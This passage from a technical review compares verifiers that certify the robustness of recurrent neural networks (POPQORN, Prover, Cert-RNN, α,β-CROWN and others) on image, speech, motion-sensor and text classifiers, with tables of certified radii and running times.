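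Shi and colleagues tested LSTMs with a limit of 300 seconds per input. The first network in the table is Prover's seven-frame MNIST classifier, at $\epsilon = 0.01$. The others take CIFAR-10 images as four patches, at $\epsilon = 1/255$. The test set for these networks leaves out inputs that plain CROWN certifies or that an attack breaks.

| Network | Prover | α,β-CROWN without branching | GenBaB | Not broken by an attack |
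|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 frames, 32 units | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

The attack broke only 2 of the 100 MNIST images, which further suggests that slack causes most of Prover's failures there. Most of the improvement over Prover comes before any branching. α,β-CROWN relaxes the sigmoid, the tanh and the multiplication separately, which is looser in volume than Prover's direct planes. It still certifies 19 more images, which suggests that fitting the relaxation to the property being verified matters more than fitting it to the surface, although the two programs also differ in other ways.

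Branching itself certifies two to five more inputs per LSTM, but on a feed-forward network with sine activations it raised the number certified from 4 to 60 out of 100. Part of the reason may be that a single split only halves the gap of a product, while it makes a ReLU exact and cuts the gap of a smooth curve to roughly a quarter. Results on vision transformers, which also multiply varying signals, are consistent with this. For the smallest one, splitting only the ReLUs certified 47 inputs, and splitting everything certified 49.

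### Controllers unrolled over time

A neural network that controls a physical system is also part of a recurrence, because the controller reads the state, the system moves to a new state, and the same computation repeats. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, treat the controller and the system as one computation, bound it step by step, and split the set of starting states into pieces. One graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. This works when the state has only a few variables, but an image classifier with 784 uncertain pixels has too many inputs to split this way.

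*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) also splits states in the middle of the unrolled sequence. To choose between splitting a state and splitting a neuron in the controller, its verifier, CLIPPER, uses gradients to estimate how much each split would improve the bound. After splitting a state, it recomputes the reachable sets for the remaining steps from each half, as Lin and Hong do for hidden states.

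Akinwande and colleagues tested where splits help most by limiting the verifier to 96 cases and comparing splits at any step with splits of only the starting states. Allowing splits at any step reduced the volume of the final reachable set by a factor of 1.4 on one benchmark and 1.7 on another, but took 25% and 15% longer, respectively. The start of the sequence is therefore not always the best place to split.

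CLIPPER produced results for 10 of 12 control problems with horizons of up to 50 steps, and the next best tool did so for 8. These figures don't carry over directly to sequence classifiers, because the controllers are feed-forward, the state has at most 12 variables instead of dozens or hundreds of hidden units, and uncertainty enters mainly through the starting state rather than through a new perturbed frame at every step. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer to the recurrent case. It uses hybrid zonotopes, in which some error terms can take only the values $-1$ and $1$.

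## Speed and precision of the verifiers in controlled comparisons

Most of the work in certifying an LSTM goes into finding planes that bound the gate products. POPQORN finds each plane by gradient descent, Prover by solving a small linear program, and Cert-RNN by evaluating a formula. Separate comparisons of Prover and Cert-RNN with POPQORN on the same networks show how much these choices affect running time and certified radius.

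### POPQORN's own running times

Ko and colleagues certified 1,000 samples per LSTM on a server with 16 Tesla K80 GPUs. This took about 4 hours for networks with 4 input frames and a day for networks with 14. If all the GPUs were busy throughout, each sample took about 230 GPU-seconds at 4 frames and 1,400 at 14.

The measured time grew sixfold between these lengths, while the number of planes grew 3.5-fold and the number of step substitutions grew 10.5-fold. All the experiments without LSTMs took about 10 hours in total on a single GPU.

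### Prover against POPQORN

Ryou and colleagues also measured speed in their slice-by-slice experiment on the seven-frame MNIST LSTM. They used only ten images because POPQORN is slow. All three methods used the same bisection procedure. The running times are for the first slice, which takes longest because the uncertainty passes through all seven steps.

| Verifier | Average time per image, first slice | Speed relative to POPQORN |
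|---|---|---|
| Prover, one plane per bound | 65 s | 33 times as fast |
| Prover, learned mixtures | 348 s | 6 times as fast |
| POPQORN | 2,160 s | 1 |

Both versions of Prover certified larger radii than POPQORN on every slice, and the learned mixtures gave the largest. The paper shows the radii only in a plot, so it's hard to say how large the gain is.

Each running time covers a whole search for a radius. In a separate test of the same architecture, checking a single $\epsilon$ with learned mixtures took 32 seconds, so the search probably tries about ten values. Each value requires up to 1,344 planes (7 steps × 32 units × 3 products × 2 bounds). If finding planes takes most of the running time, the linear program takes roughly 5 milliseconds per plane and gradient descent roughly 160.

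Ten images are enough to establish a 33-fold difference in speed, but they are a small sample for comparing radii. The speed ratio may also depend on how POPQORN was run. It took 2,160 seconds on a Tesla V100, longer than the 1,400 GPU-seconds that Ko and colleagues needed for twice as many frames on much older hardware. Batching may be one reason, since a GPU can process many samples at once and the time per sample may be much shorter in a run of 1,000 than for one sample alone.

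### Cert-RNN against POPQORN

Du and colleagues ran a larger comparison of the verifiers, using 17 digit classifiers (8 vanilla networks and 9 LSTMs) and 1,000 correctly classified test examples for each. They repeated each experiment five times on a server with one GTX 1080 Ti. The radii cover changes to one frame at a time.

The paper labels its networks by "layers", but these appear to be frames, as in POPQORN. It describes the data as pen strokes, but the networks probably read image slices, since the paper normalises pixel values and counts 392 inputs per frame for a two-frame network, half the pixels in a 28-by-28 image.

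The table gives a selection of the results. Every network in it has 32 units except the two-frame LSTM, which has 64.

| Network | POPQORN radius | Cert-RNN radius | Ratio | POPQORN time (min) | Cert-RNN time (min) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla, 2 frames | 0.0084 | 0.0157 | 1.87 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.2 |
| Vanilla, 14 frames | 0.0190 | 0.0270 | 1.42 | 1.44 | 13.44 | 0.1 |
| LSTM, 1 frame | 0.0152 | 0.0187 | 1.23 | 46.78 | 2.66 | 17.6 |
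| LSTM, 2 frames | 0.0145 | 0.0167 | 1.15 | 246.50 | 11.92 | 20.7 |
| LSTM, 4 frames | 0.0093 | 0.0095 | 1.02 | 551.70 | 29.24 | 18.9 |
| LSTM, 7 frames | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 1.04 | 1,522.77 | 90.99 | 16.7 |

The paper's headline precision figure, a radius 1.86 times as large, comes from the first row, where the rounded entries give 1.87. At a perturbation of 0.01, Cert-RNN certified about 75% of the examples for this network and POPQORN about 25%. This is a vanilla network, which has no gate products. On the nine LSTMs, the gain in radius ranges from 2% to 29%, and it is at most 5% on the three that read four or more frames.

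In the main speed comparison, Cert-RNN takes 2.66 minutes against 46.78, a factor of 17.6. The paper's related-work section gives a factor of 23 for the same network, but no row of the results supports this. The factor ranges from 10.8 to 20.7 over the nine LSTMs, so 17.6 is the figure to use. It comes from an LSTM that appears to read a single frame and so doesn't use its recurrence, but the factor is similar at 7 frames, so the speed advantage also holds for longer sequences.

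On the vanilla digit networks, Cert-RNN was 4 to 9 times slower than POPQORN. Du and colleagues say this is because POPQORN's code runs in parallel and theirs doesn't. If so, the LSTM results understate how much computation Cert-RNN's formulas save. On vanilla networks for text and web addresses, POPQORN was 12 to 33 times slower than Cert-RNN. It took 1,342 minutes for movie reviews of about 22 words, compared with 1.44 minutes for 14-frame digits. The longer sequences can't account for such a large increase, and Du and colleagues don't explain it.

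The tables don't show whether the minutes are per example. If they were, 1,000 examples would have taken POPQORN almost three years on the seven-frame LSTM, unless it processed many at once. The times are therefore probably for the whole test set or a large batch. The ratios are unaffected as long as both tools' times cover the same number of examples.

There are reasons to be careful with the small gains on the longer LSTMs:

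- **Statistical tests.** Du and colleagues report significance tests only for the vanilla networks, where every p-value is below $10^{-6}$. For the four-frame LSTM with 32 units, the average radii differ by 0.0002 and the standard deviation across examples is 0.0045. With 1,000 examples the difference could still be real, but showing this would take a comparison image by image.
- **Soundness.** If the program uses the printed formula for Cert-RNN's upper plane, which isn't valid on every box, some of its radii may be slightly too large.
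- **Errors in the tables.** When all frames may change, the seven-frame vanilla network with 32 units has a listed radius of 0.0044. When only one may change, it is 0.0037. Giving the attacker more freedom can't make a network more robust, so at least one entry is probably wrong.

The paper also isolates the effect of the planes by comparing Cert-RNN with the simpler Cert-RNN-Pre. Fitting planes directly to the product raised the radius by 25% to 81% on the nine LSTMs but took 3 to 5 times as long.

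Cert-RNN-Pre's radii were smaller than POPQORN's on all nine. Since Cert-RNN and Cert-RNN-Pre both track correlations between neurons, Cert-RNN's advantage on LSTMs seems to come mostly from its choice of planes.

### Ranking Prover and Cert-RNN

The Prover and Cert-RNN papers don't test each other's verifiers, but both compare against POPQORN on a one-layer LSTM with 7 frames and 32 units, which allows an indirect ranking. Cert-RNN was about 17 times as fast as POPQORN there, which would put its speed between those of the two versions of Prover. Prover would seem more precise, since its advantage over POPQORN is visible in a plot and Cert-RNN's is 4%.

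I don't think this ranking is reliable. The networks were trained separately, the GPUs differ, and one paper measured time per image while the other probably measured time per batch. POPQORN's results also depend on how many gradient steps it is allowed to take for each plane. More steps make it slower but its planes tighter, which can change both the speed ratio and the radius ratio. In both comparisons, the researchers ran the competitor's tool as well as their own.

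The later work described above doesn't settle the question either. Shi and colleagues compared GenBaB with Prover, and RNN-Guard's experiments compared its bounds with Cert-RNN's zonotope. A direct test would run the verifiers on the same trained networks and the same machine. It should also include an attack, because finding a misclassified input inside a certified radius would show that the verifier is unsound. Neither comparison with POPQORN reports an attack.

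### Certifying through a Lipschitz constant

RNN-SDP, the convex relaxation of Hamelbeck and Schiffer, bounds a Lipschitz constant without using intervals or planes. Suppose the first of two classes outscores the second by $M$ at the original input, and the difference between their scores has Lipschitz constant $L$. Then the second class can't overtake the first within a Euclidean distance of $M/L$, measured over the whole sequence.

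To bound $L$, the method compares two runs of the unrolled network. Let $\Delta v_r$ be the difference between the runs in the pre-activation of neuron $r$, and let $\Delta h_r$ be the difference in its output. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so $\Delta h_r$ lies between 0 and $\Delta v_r$, and therefore

$$\Delta h_r\,(\Delta v_r - \Delta h_r) \ge 0.$$

The method then looks for the smallest $\rho$ for which there are weights $\lambda_r \ge 0$ with

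$$\|\Delta y\|^2 - \rho\left(\|\Delta x\|^2 + \|\Delta h^{(0)}\|^2\right) + 2\sum_r \lambda_r\, \Delta h_r\,(\Delta v_r - \Delta h_r) \;\le\; 0$$

for all values of $\Delta x$, $\Delta h^{(0)}$ and $\Delta h_r$. Here $y$ is the network's output, and the sum runs over all neurons at all steps. For any real pair of runs the sum is non-negative, so the other terms can't add up to more than 0, and $\sqrt\rho$ is a valid Lipschitz constant. The left-hand side is quadratic in the differences, so the condition says that a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Minimising $\rho$ under such a condition is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

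For a single neuron, $y = \tanh(wx + b)$, the condition holds if $\lambda > \tfrac12$ and $\rho \ge \lambda^2 w^2/(2\lambda - 1)$. The smallest such $\rho$ is $w^2$, at $\lambda = 1$. The resulting constant, $|w|$, is exact because tanh has slope 1 at zero.

The back-substitution verifiers treat the initial hidden state as fixed. Hamelbeck and Schiffer treat it as an input because controllers often restart their networks, and an error in the starting state then never has time to fade.

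Two searches for the worst pair of inputs gave lower limits on the true constant to compare with the certified one. One sampled 10 million random pairs and the other used gradient ascent from five starting points. Random sampling found smaller constants than gradient ascent, and the difference grew with sequence length. Comparing the certified bound with random sampling alone would therefore have made it look looser than it is.

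Overestimating $L$ by roughly 30% on long sequences, as measured against gradient ascent, shrinks a radius $M/L$ by about 23%. This result is not comparable with POPQORN's much larger gap at 14 frames, where the attack radius was more than 30 times the certified one, because Hamelbeck and Schiffer used stable networks that predict water levels and tested no other verifier.

The constant also holds for all inputs, so it doesn't improve when $\epsilon$ is small. A variant that restricts inputs to $[-1, 1]$ lowered it by only 1.1% on average. The paper doesn't test a much smaller range, such as a small ball around one sequence, where many neurons may be saturated and have slopes far below 1.

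Matrix size may be another limit. The matrix has one row for every input value and every hidden unit at every step, or 1,264 rows for a 14-frame MNIST network with 32 units. Hamelbeck and Schiffer give no running times. The method covers vanilla networks but not LSTMs or GRUs, whose gate products would need a different inequality because the slope of $\sigma(x)\,y$ in $x$ depends on $y$.

### Recurrent networks in current tools

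Prover, POPQORN and Cert-RNN are research programs built for recurrent networks. General-purpose verifiers can handle a recurrent network if they can relax every operation in its unrolled form. Shi and colleagues showed in tests that α,β-CROWN can do this for LSTMs. A GRU consists of the same operations, so the method should also work for GRUs. α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with the Python library auto_LiRPA.

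LeCates and Wu (2026) present a C++ alternative to that library in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*. Luna supports affine layers, ReLU, sigmoid, addition, subtraction and several operations that rearrange data. It doesn't support tanh or the multiplication of two variables, so it can't handle an LSTM or a GRU. It should handle an unrolled vanilla RNN with ReLU if the exported file spells out each time step.

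A comparison of Luna with auto_LiRPA used benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2025, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers. Luna can run 11 of the 16 benchmarks in the regular track. These include image classifiers, controllers, malware detection and sentence classification, but none of the networks is recurrent. On a GPU, Luna was 1.5 to 3.8 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, and its average bounds were at least as tight on all but one benchmark.

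Like α,β-CROWN, Luna tunes the slopes of its lines by gradient descent, including the lines it uses to compute pre-activation bounds. This could matter more for recurrent networks than its speed. Luna also keeps the tightest pre-activation bound found so far for each neuron, so tuning for the output can't loosen the earlier bounds.

This could slow the growth of slack over time in an unrolled network, but the verifier must recompute the intermediate bounds in every round of tuning.

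## Case studies on speech and motion-sensor classifiers

In the comparisons on digits, each frame was a strip of pixels, and the attacker could change the network's input directly. Someone who tampers with a recording changes the sound samples, but a speech classifier usually reads features that a fixed program computes from short stretches of the waveform. A certificate for the features alone doesn't show which changes to the sound it covers, so Ryou and colleagues extend back-substitution through this program to the waveform. The first version of their paper, *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), presents this as the first study to certify speech classification with recurrent networks.

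### From waveform to features

The program cuts the recording into short, overlapping windows and turns each one into a frame of features. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the samples in one window.

1. It multiplies the samples by fixed weights $w_n$ that fade out towards the window's edges and applies a Fourier transform. For each frequency $k$ this gives a real part $R_k = \sum_n w_n x_n \cos(2\pi k n/N)$ and an imaginary part $I_k$, the same sum with $-\sin$.
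2. It squares both parts to get the power at that frequency, $P_k = R_k^2 + I_k^2$.
3. It adds up the power in overlapping frequency bands, $E_b = \sum_k M_{bk} P_k$, with non-negative weights $M_{bk}$. These are the Mel filters, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly like human pitch perception.
4. It takes the logarithm of each band's energy. The values $\log E_b$ are the features that the LSTM reads.

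Stages 1 and 3 are weighted sums whose weights don't depend on the recording or $\epsilon$, so back-substitution handles them exactly, as it does affine layers. The square and the logarithm are nonlinear, but each has only one input, so the verifier can bound them with lines instead of the planes it needs for gate products.

Back-substitution through the LSTM ends with a linear expression in the features. Prover then replaces each logarithm with a linear bound, inserts the Mel weights, replaces each square with a linear bound and inserts the Fourier weights, which gives a linear expression in the samples. Neighbouring windows share samples, so the verifier has to add up all the coefficients of each sample $n$ into a total $\omega_n$ before taking absolute values. The perturbation then contributes $\epsilon \sum_n |\omega_n|$ to the bound.

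### Lines for the square and the logarithm

For $x \in [l, u]$, the product $(x - l)(u - x)$ is never negative. Multiplying it out gives the upper line for the square, which is the chord:

$$x^2 \le (l+u)\,x - l u.$$

The lower line comes from $(x-d)^2 \ge 0$, which holds for any $d$:

$$x^2 \ge 2 d x - d^2.$$

This is the tangent at $d$. The midpoint $d = (l+u)/2$ leaves the smallest area between the line and the curve.

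Using the tangent at the midpoint as the square's lower bound can cause trouble two stages later, because the logarithm is defined only for positive numbers. Suppose $R_k$ lies between 1 and 5. The tangent to $x^2$ at 3 is $6x - 9$, which equals $-3$ at $x = 1$, although the square is never below 1 on this interval. If the lower bound on a band's energy is negative, the verifier can't bound the energy's logarithm from below with a line.

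For positive $l$, the tangent's value at $x = l$ is $d(2l - d)$, so it stays positive as long as $0 < d < 2l$. A lower line that satisfies this uses

$$d = \min\left(\frac{l+u}{2},\; 2l - \delta\right)$$

with a small threshold $\delta > 0$. The cap matters only if $u$ is more than about three times $l$. On $[1, 5]$ it moves the tangent point from 3 to just below 2, which makes the enclosed area about 75% larger but keeps the bound positive. For an interval below zero, the rule is the mirror image. Ryou and colleagues also use a small threshold to keep their bounds away from zero.

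If the interval contains zero in its interior, the square can be zero, and the only non-negative lower line is the constant 0. The band's energy still has a positive lower bound if the interval of another coefficient in the band excludes zero. Otherwise, the logarithm has no lower bound unless the program replaces very small energies with a fixed floor.

This is most likely to happen in quiet passages. For a window of 256 equally weighted samples, the worst perturbation can move $R_k$ by about $163\epsilon$. A steady tone of amplitude $A$ that is in phase with the cosine contributes $128A$, so it keeps $R_k$ away from zero once $A$ exceeds about $1.3\epsilon$. Random background noise mostly cancels in the sum and contributes only about 11 times its typical sample value, so that value would have to be about $14\epsilon$ to keep $R_k$ away from zero.

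The logarithm curves the other way, so its lower line is the chord and its upper line is a tangent. For an energy $E \in [l, u]$ with $l > 0$ and midpoint $c = (l+u)/2$,

$$\log l + \frac{\log u - \log l}{u - l}\,(E - l) \;\le\; \log E \;\le\; \log c + \frac{E - c}{c}.$$

The tangent at the midpoint again gives the relaxation with the smallest area. Scaling the energy only adds a constant to its logarithm, so the gaps depend on the ratio $u/l$ and not on how loud the band is.

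| $u/l$ | Largest gap, lower line | Largest gap, upper line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 2.94 |

If the perturbation can change a coefficient by 50% in either direction, the largest possible value of its square is nine times the smallest, and this ratio grows quickly as the relative change increases. Because the attacker's budget is the same for every sample, it loosens the bounds for quiet frequency bands much more than those for loud ones.

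A window with only two samples shows what the lines gain over intervals. The Fourier transform of $(x_1, x_2)$ is $R_0 = x_1 + x_2$ and $R_1 = x_1 - x_2$. Let $x_1 = 1 \pm 0.1$ and $x_2 = 0.5 \pm 0.1$, and suppose the classifier depends on $P_0 - P_1$. Since $R_0 \in [1.3, 1.7]$ and $R_1 \in [0.3, 0.7]$, intervals give a lower bound of $1.69 - 0.49 = 1.20$. With lines, it is

$$P_0 - P_1 \;\ge\; (3R_0 - 2.25) - (R_1 - 0.21) \;=\; 2x_1 + 4x_2 - 2.04 \;\ge\; 1.36.$$

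The true minimum is 1.44. Interval analysis combines the smallest $R_0$ with the largest $R_1$, but the first requires $x_1 = 0.9$ and the second $x_1 = 1.1$. In a real recording, hundreds of samples each affect many frequencies and more than one window, so interval analysis can lose much more of this dependence.

### What a decibel budget allows

Ryou and colleagues measure perturbations in decibels relative to the recording, as Carlini and Wagner did in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018). The level is $20 \log_{10}$ of the ratio between the largest change to any sample and the largest sample in the recording. Quieter perturbations have more negative levels, and a level 20 dB lower means a perturbation one-tenth the size.

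The table converts the levels by arithmetic. The last column assumes 16-bit audio, which stores each sample as a whole number of steps, and a recording whose loudest sample reaches the full 32,768 steps.

| Level | Largest change as a share of the peak | Largest change in 16-bit steps |
|---|---|---|
| -110 dB | 0.0000032 | 0.1 |
| -100 dB | 0.00001 | 0.33 |
| -90 dB | 0.000032 | 1.04 |
| -80 dB | 0.0001 | 3.3 |
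| -70 dB | 0.00032 | 10 |

Rounding to 16 bits can move a sample by half a step, about -96 dB at full scale. The -100 and -110 dB budgets are smaller than that, so they contain no 16-bit file other than the original, and running the network once on the original would be enough to check files in that format. The -90 dB budget allows a change of one step only if the recording's peak is above about 31,600 steps, so for most recordings it also contains no other 16-bit file. From -80 dB upwards, the budget includes different 16-bit recordings, provided the peak is at least 10,000 steps. At every budget, the certificates also cover changes made after the program has converted the samples to floating-point numbers, but an attacker who can make those changes is much less interesting.

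Published attacks use perturbations far louder than any of these levels. Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech transcribe the first 100 test recordings of Mozilla's Common Voice dataset as sentences of their choice, feeding the altered audio directly to the system. The average distortion was -31 dB, or about 920 steps for a full-scale recording, which is roughly 900 times the amplitude of a -90 dB perturbation and 90 times that of a -70 dB one. Forcing a chosen sentence is harder than changing one label among ten, so an attack on a small classifier could probably succeed with less distortion. Still, the certified levels would have to be many times higher to cover the perturbations attackers have used.

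### Spoken digits and speech commands

The Free Spoken Digit Dataset (FSDD) contains 3,000 recordings of the ten digits. Ryou and colleagues trained a network with two LSTM layers of 32 units, which reads an average of 14.7 frames per recording and classifies 83.6% of the test recordings correctly. The network computes about 2,800 gate products per recording, compared with 672 for their seven-frame image classifier. They tested perturbations from -90 to -70 dB.

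To measure how much the linear bounds on the square and logarithm contribute, they also ran Prover with interval bounds for the preprocessing and the same LSTM analysis.

| Perturbation | Certified, intervals for preprocessing | Certified, lines for preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| -90 dB | 61% | 86% |
| -80 dB | 20% | 70% |

These percentages must refer to the correctly classified recordings, since 86% exceeds the network's accuracy. Prover correctly classified and certified about 72% of all recordings at -90 dB. This is one of the cleaner experiments on recurrent verifiers, because the network, the recordings and the treatment of the gates stay the same. The advantage of lines grows from 25 to 50 percentage points as the budget increases tenfold in power, or about threefold in amplitude. Analysing the LSTM well helps little if its input has already lost the dependence between features.

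Google's Speech Commands dataset is harder, with about 106,000 recordings and 35 classes. A certificate has to rule out 34 other classes instead of nine. The network that Ryou and colleagues tested has an accuracy of 80%. Prover certified 75% of recordings at -110 dB and 46% at -100 dB, and both perturbation limits are smaller than one 16-bit step.

More recently, Lin and colleagues compared Prover on both datasets with DeepPrism, their verifier that also penalises the surface area between its planes. Each tool used one plane per bound instead of learned mixtures.

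| Perturbation | Digits, Prover | Digits, DeepPrism | Commands, Prover | Commands, DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -90 dB | 86% | 88% | 14% | 14% |
| -85 dB | 81% | 84% | 6% | 8% |
| -80 dB | 70% | 72% | 3% | 3% |

Prover's results on digits match those of Ryou and colleagues exactly at -90 and -80 dB. On commands at -100 dB, Prover certified 44% here and 46% in the original study, so the earlier figures seem reproducible. DeepPrism was about 4% faster on digits and 15% faster on commands.

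The gain from better planes is at most three percentage points, much smaller than on images. For a four-frame MNIST classifier with one layer of 32 units and $\epsilon = 0.012$, DeepPrism certified 83% and Prover 45%. One possible reason is that much of the slack in the speech pipeline arises before the first gate product, in the square and the logarithm, which DeepPrism's new planes don't affect. The interval experiment shows that these stages can matter a great deal, but it doesn't measure how much slack remains once the verifier uses lines instead of intervals. Another possibility is that some of the uncertified recordings are vulnerable. Neither study reports an attack at the same budget as its certified shares, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

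At -90 dB, the certified share is 86% on digits and 14% on commands. The two tasks differ in their recordings and trained networks as well as their number of classes, so the number of classes may not explain the whole gap. Restricting the commands network to ten of its classes would show how much the number of competing classes matters.

The comparison with RNN-Guard, the third verifier in these experiments, is less reliable. Lin and colleagues report that it certified 51%, 39%, 27%, 11% and 0% of the digits as the perturbation rose from -100 to -80 dB. The same five numbers appear in the same order in their results for movie reviews, which use a different kind of perturbation, so at least one column is probably a copying error.

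### Motion sensors

Ryou and colleagues' largest recurrent network classifies human activities, such as walking or sitting down, from smartphone accelerometer and gyroscope data in the Human Activities and Postural Transitions (HAPT) dataset. The network has four LSTM layers of 256 units and an accuracy of 88%.

Each frame adds 3,072 gate products, 16 times as many as in the digit network. Prover has to find an upper and a lower plane for each, or 6,144 planes per frame. Its running times on images imply roughly 5 milliseconds per plane, so each frame would take about half a minute without parallel processing.

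Ryou and colleagues plot the certified shares as curves over a range of perturbation sizes and don't give percentages in the text. The case study therefore mainly shows that the linear-program planes and back-substitution can be run on a network far larger than the ones on which POPQORN and Cert-RNN were compared. It is weaker evidence about robustness, partly because motion data have no equivalent of the decibel scale for judging the size of a perturbation. The natural comparisons would be the sensor's own noise and the way people carry their phones.

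Tilting a phone by one degree changes the reading of a horizontal axis by about 1.7% of gravity in every frame. An $l_\infty$ ball that contains this change also contains many jittery signals that no tilt could produce. A verifier could instead treat the three tilt angles as the uncertain inputs, and would then track three variables through the network rather than one per reading. The rotation would need a relaxation, as the square and logarithm did for speech.

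### Later work on audio and other pipelines

*Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (Pal and Johnson, 2023) uses a forward method based on star sets, which resemble zonotopes but can also impose linear constraints on the error terms. It perturbs the extracted features, so the analysis doesn't cover the step that extracts them from the waveform.

One network tells white, brown and pink noise apart from two features per frame, the centre and the slope of the Mel spectrum. Two others work on recordings of nine speakers pronouncing Japanese vowels, with 12 coefficients per frame and 7 to 29 frames. The perturbations are enormous compared with those in the speech studies, at 50% to 90% of the mean feature value. Pal and Johnson report these shares of robust sequences:

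| Classifier | One frame changes, 50% | One frame changes, 90% | All frames change, 50% | All frames change, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise type, LSTM | 98% | 63% | 80% | 8% |
| Vowels, LSTM | 100% | 100% | 75% | 8% |
| Vowels, convolutional layers and LSTM | 97% | 97% | 66% | 0% |

Here all features in the affected frames may change. The percentages look much stronger than any of Prover's results, but they depend on a rule for multiplying two star sets that isn't sound as printed. The rule multiplies the centres and keeps the deviations of both factors unchanged. If one factor lies between 1 and 3 and the other between 2 and 4, the true product ranges from 2 to 12. The rule gives a centre of 6 and two deviations of 1, so even if both apply to the same number, the result only covers 4 to 8. The percentages are therefore not proofs unless the program uses a different rule.

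Two of the results appear inconsistent. For the vowel LSTM at 50%, 68% of sequences are robust when one feature may change in every frame, and 75% are robust when all features may change. The second test allows every change the first does, so its percentage should be no higher, unless the perturbation size means something different in the two tests.

*STR-Cert* (2024) certifies systems that read text in images, using Prover's planes for their LSTM layers. As in the speech classifiers, the recurrent network is one stage in a longer pipeline, and the verifier must carry linear bounds through every stage.

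These studies provide no comparable certificate for speech-to-text, the kind of system that Carlini and Wagner attacked. Speech systems commonly read 50 to 100 frames per second, so a five-second sentence has several hundred frames, while the digit recordings have about 15. Slack in the bounds would therefore build up over far more steps. The claim is also harder to prove because the output is a whole sentence, and the verifier would have to bound the competing symbols at every frame.

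*Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) applies a different technique to these systems, randomised smoothing, which runs a model on many copies of the input with random noise added and combines the answers. For a classifier that takes a majority vote, this can give a certified radius that holds with high probability. Because the method only runs the model, it needs no planes and accumulates no slack over time. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed system, not the original network, and transcripts of noisy copies seldom agree word for word, so voting between them is much harder than voting between ten digits.

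## Case studies on text classifiers

A recurrent text classifier turns each word into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and reads these vectors as frames. POPQORN and Cert-RNN can prove that the classification stays the same when such a vector changes slightly. But changing a word in a sentence replaces its vector with that of another word, which may lie far outside the certified ball. Similarly, the quietest speech budgets contained no 16-bit recording except the original.

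### Which words lie in the ball

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, with "movie" at (0.10, 0.40), "film" at (0.15, 0.37) and "movies" at (0.12, 0.46). If a verifier certifies "movie" with an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.055, the ball contains "film", whose coordinates differ by at most 0.05, but not "movies", which is 0.06 away. The classifier may well handle "movies" correctly anyway. With a radius of 0.02, the ball contains neither word.

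The radii for real text are closer to 0.02. For vanilla networks that classify movie reviews, Du and colleagues report an average of 0.0207. They used 100-dimensional word vectors from GloVe, a public set, and gave words missing from it random coordinates between -0.1 and 0.1. Two such random vectors typically differ by about 0.18 in at least one coordinate, almost nine times the radius. Synonyms should be closer than random vectors, but to fall inside the ball, a synonym would have to match the original word to within about 0.02 in all 100 coordinates. Most of these balls therefore probably contain no other word, though Du and colleagues don't count how many do.

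Proofs are most useful when many words can change at once. If only one word may change in a 22-word review with eight substitutes for each word, there are 176 variants, and running the network on all of them gives an exact answer without a verifier. With up to three changes there are about 800,000 variants, and if every word may change there are about $10^{21}$.

Back-substitution can work with lists of words instead of balls. It ends with a linear function of the frames, $\sum_t \omega^{(t)} \cdot x^{(t)} + d$. If $S_t$ contains the original word at position $t$ and its allowed substitutes, and $\phi(w)$ is the vector of word $w$, the largest possible value is

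$$\sum_t \max_{w \in S_t} \omega^{(t)} \cdot \phi(w) + d.$$

If at most $k$ words may change, the verifier computes how much the best substitute at each position would add to the bound and sums the $k$ largest gains. It must also use this maximisation to compute the pre-activation bounds.

The table compares this with other ways of covering the three words above, for $\omega = (2, 1)$. Each ball is centred on "movie" and just large enough to reach the other two words.

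| Set of allowed vectors | Largest value of $\omega \cdot x$ |
|---|---|
| The three words | 0.70 |
| $l_2$ ball, radius 0.063 | 0.74 |
| Smallest box around the words | 0.76 |
| $l_1$ ball, radius 0.08 | 0.76 |
| $l_\infty$ ball, radius 0.06 | 0.78 |

Balls also extend in directions where there are no words. For $\omega = (-1, 0)$, the three words and the box both give $-0.10$, while the $l_\infty$ ball gives $-0.04$.

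### Cert-RNN on reviews, comments and web addresses

Du and colleagues certified classifiers for movie reviews, toxic comments and malicious web addresses. All the networks have 32 hidden units, and the web-address networks read one character at a time. As with the digits, only one frame at a time may change, and the table gives average radii.

| Task | Average length | Network | Accuracy | POPQORN radius | Cert-RNN radius |
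|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 22 words | Vanilla | 76% | 0.0091 | 0.0207 |
| Movie reviews | 22 words | LSTM | 82% | no result | 0.0080 |
| Toxic comments | 34 words | Vanilla | 90% | 0.0190 | 0.0332 |
| Toxic comments | 34 words | LSTM | 93% | no result | 0.0117 |
| Web addresses | 48 characters | Vanilla | 94% | 0.0282 | 0.0361 |
| Web addresses | 48 characters | LSTM | 98% | no result | 0.0097 |

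POPQORN has no LSTM results because it took more than 24 hours even for a single word. On the vanilla networks, Cert-RNN's radii are 1.3 to 2.3 times as large as POPQORN's. The gain on movie reviews is larger than on any of the digit networks.

The LSTMs have much smaller radii than the vanilla networks. Du and colleagues present this as a general pattern and suspect that each step amplifies the error from the gate products. But in their digit results, the LSTM had the larger radius in four of the five sizes they trained in both versions. Those networks read only two to seven frames, so error that builds up over long sequences could explain why the text results differ. Another possible explanation is that the text LSTMs are more sensitive.

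A direct check is again feasible for web addresses. The embedding covers 144 characters, so a 48-character address has 6,864 variants with one character replaced, and a program can classify them all.

### Sensitive words and their position

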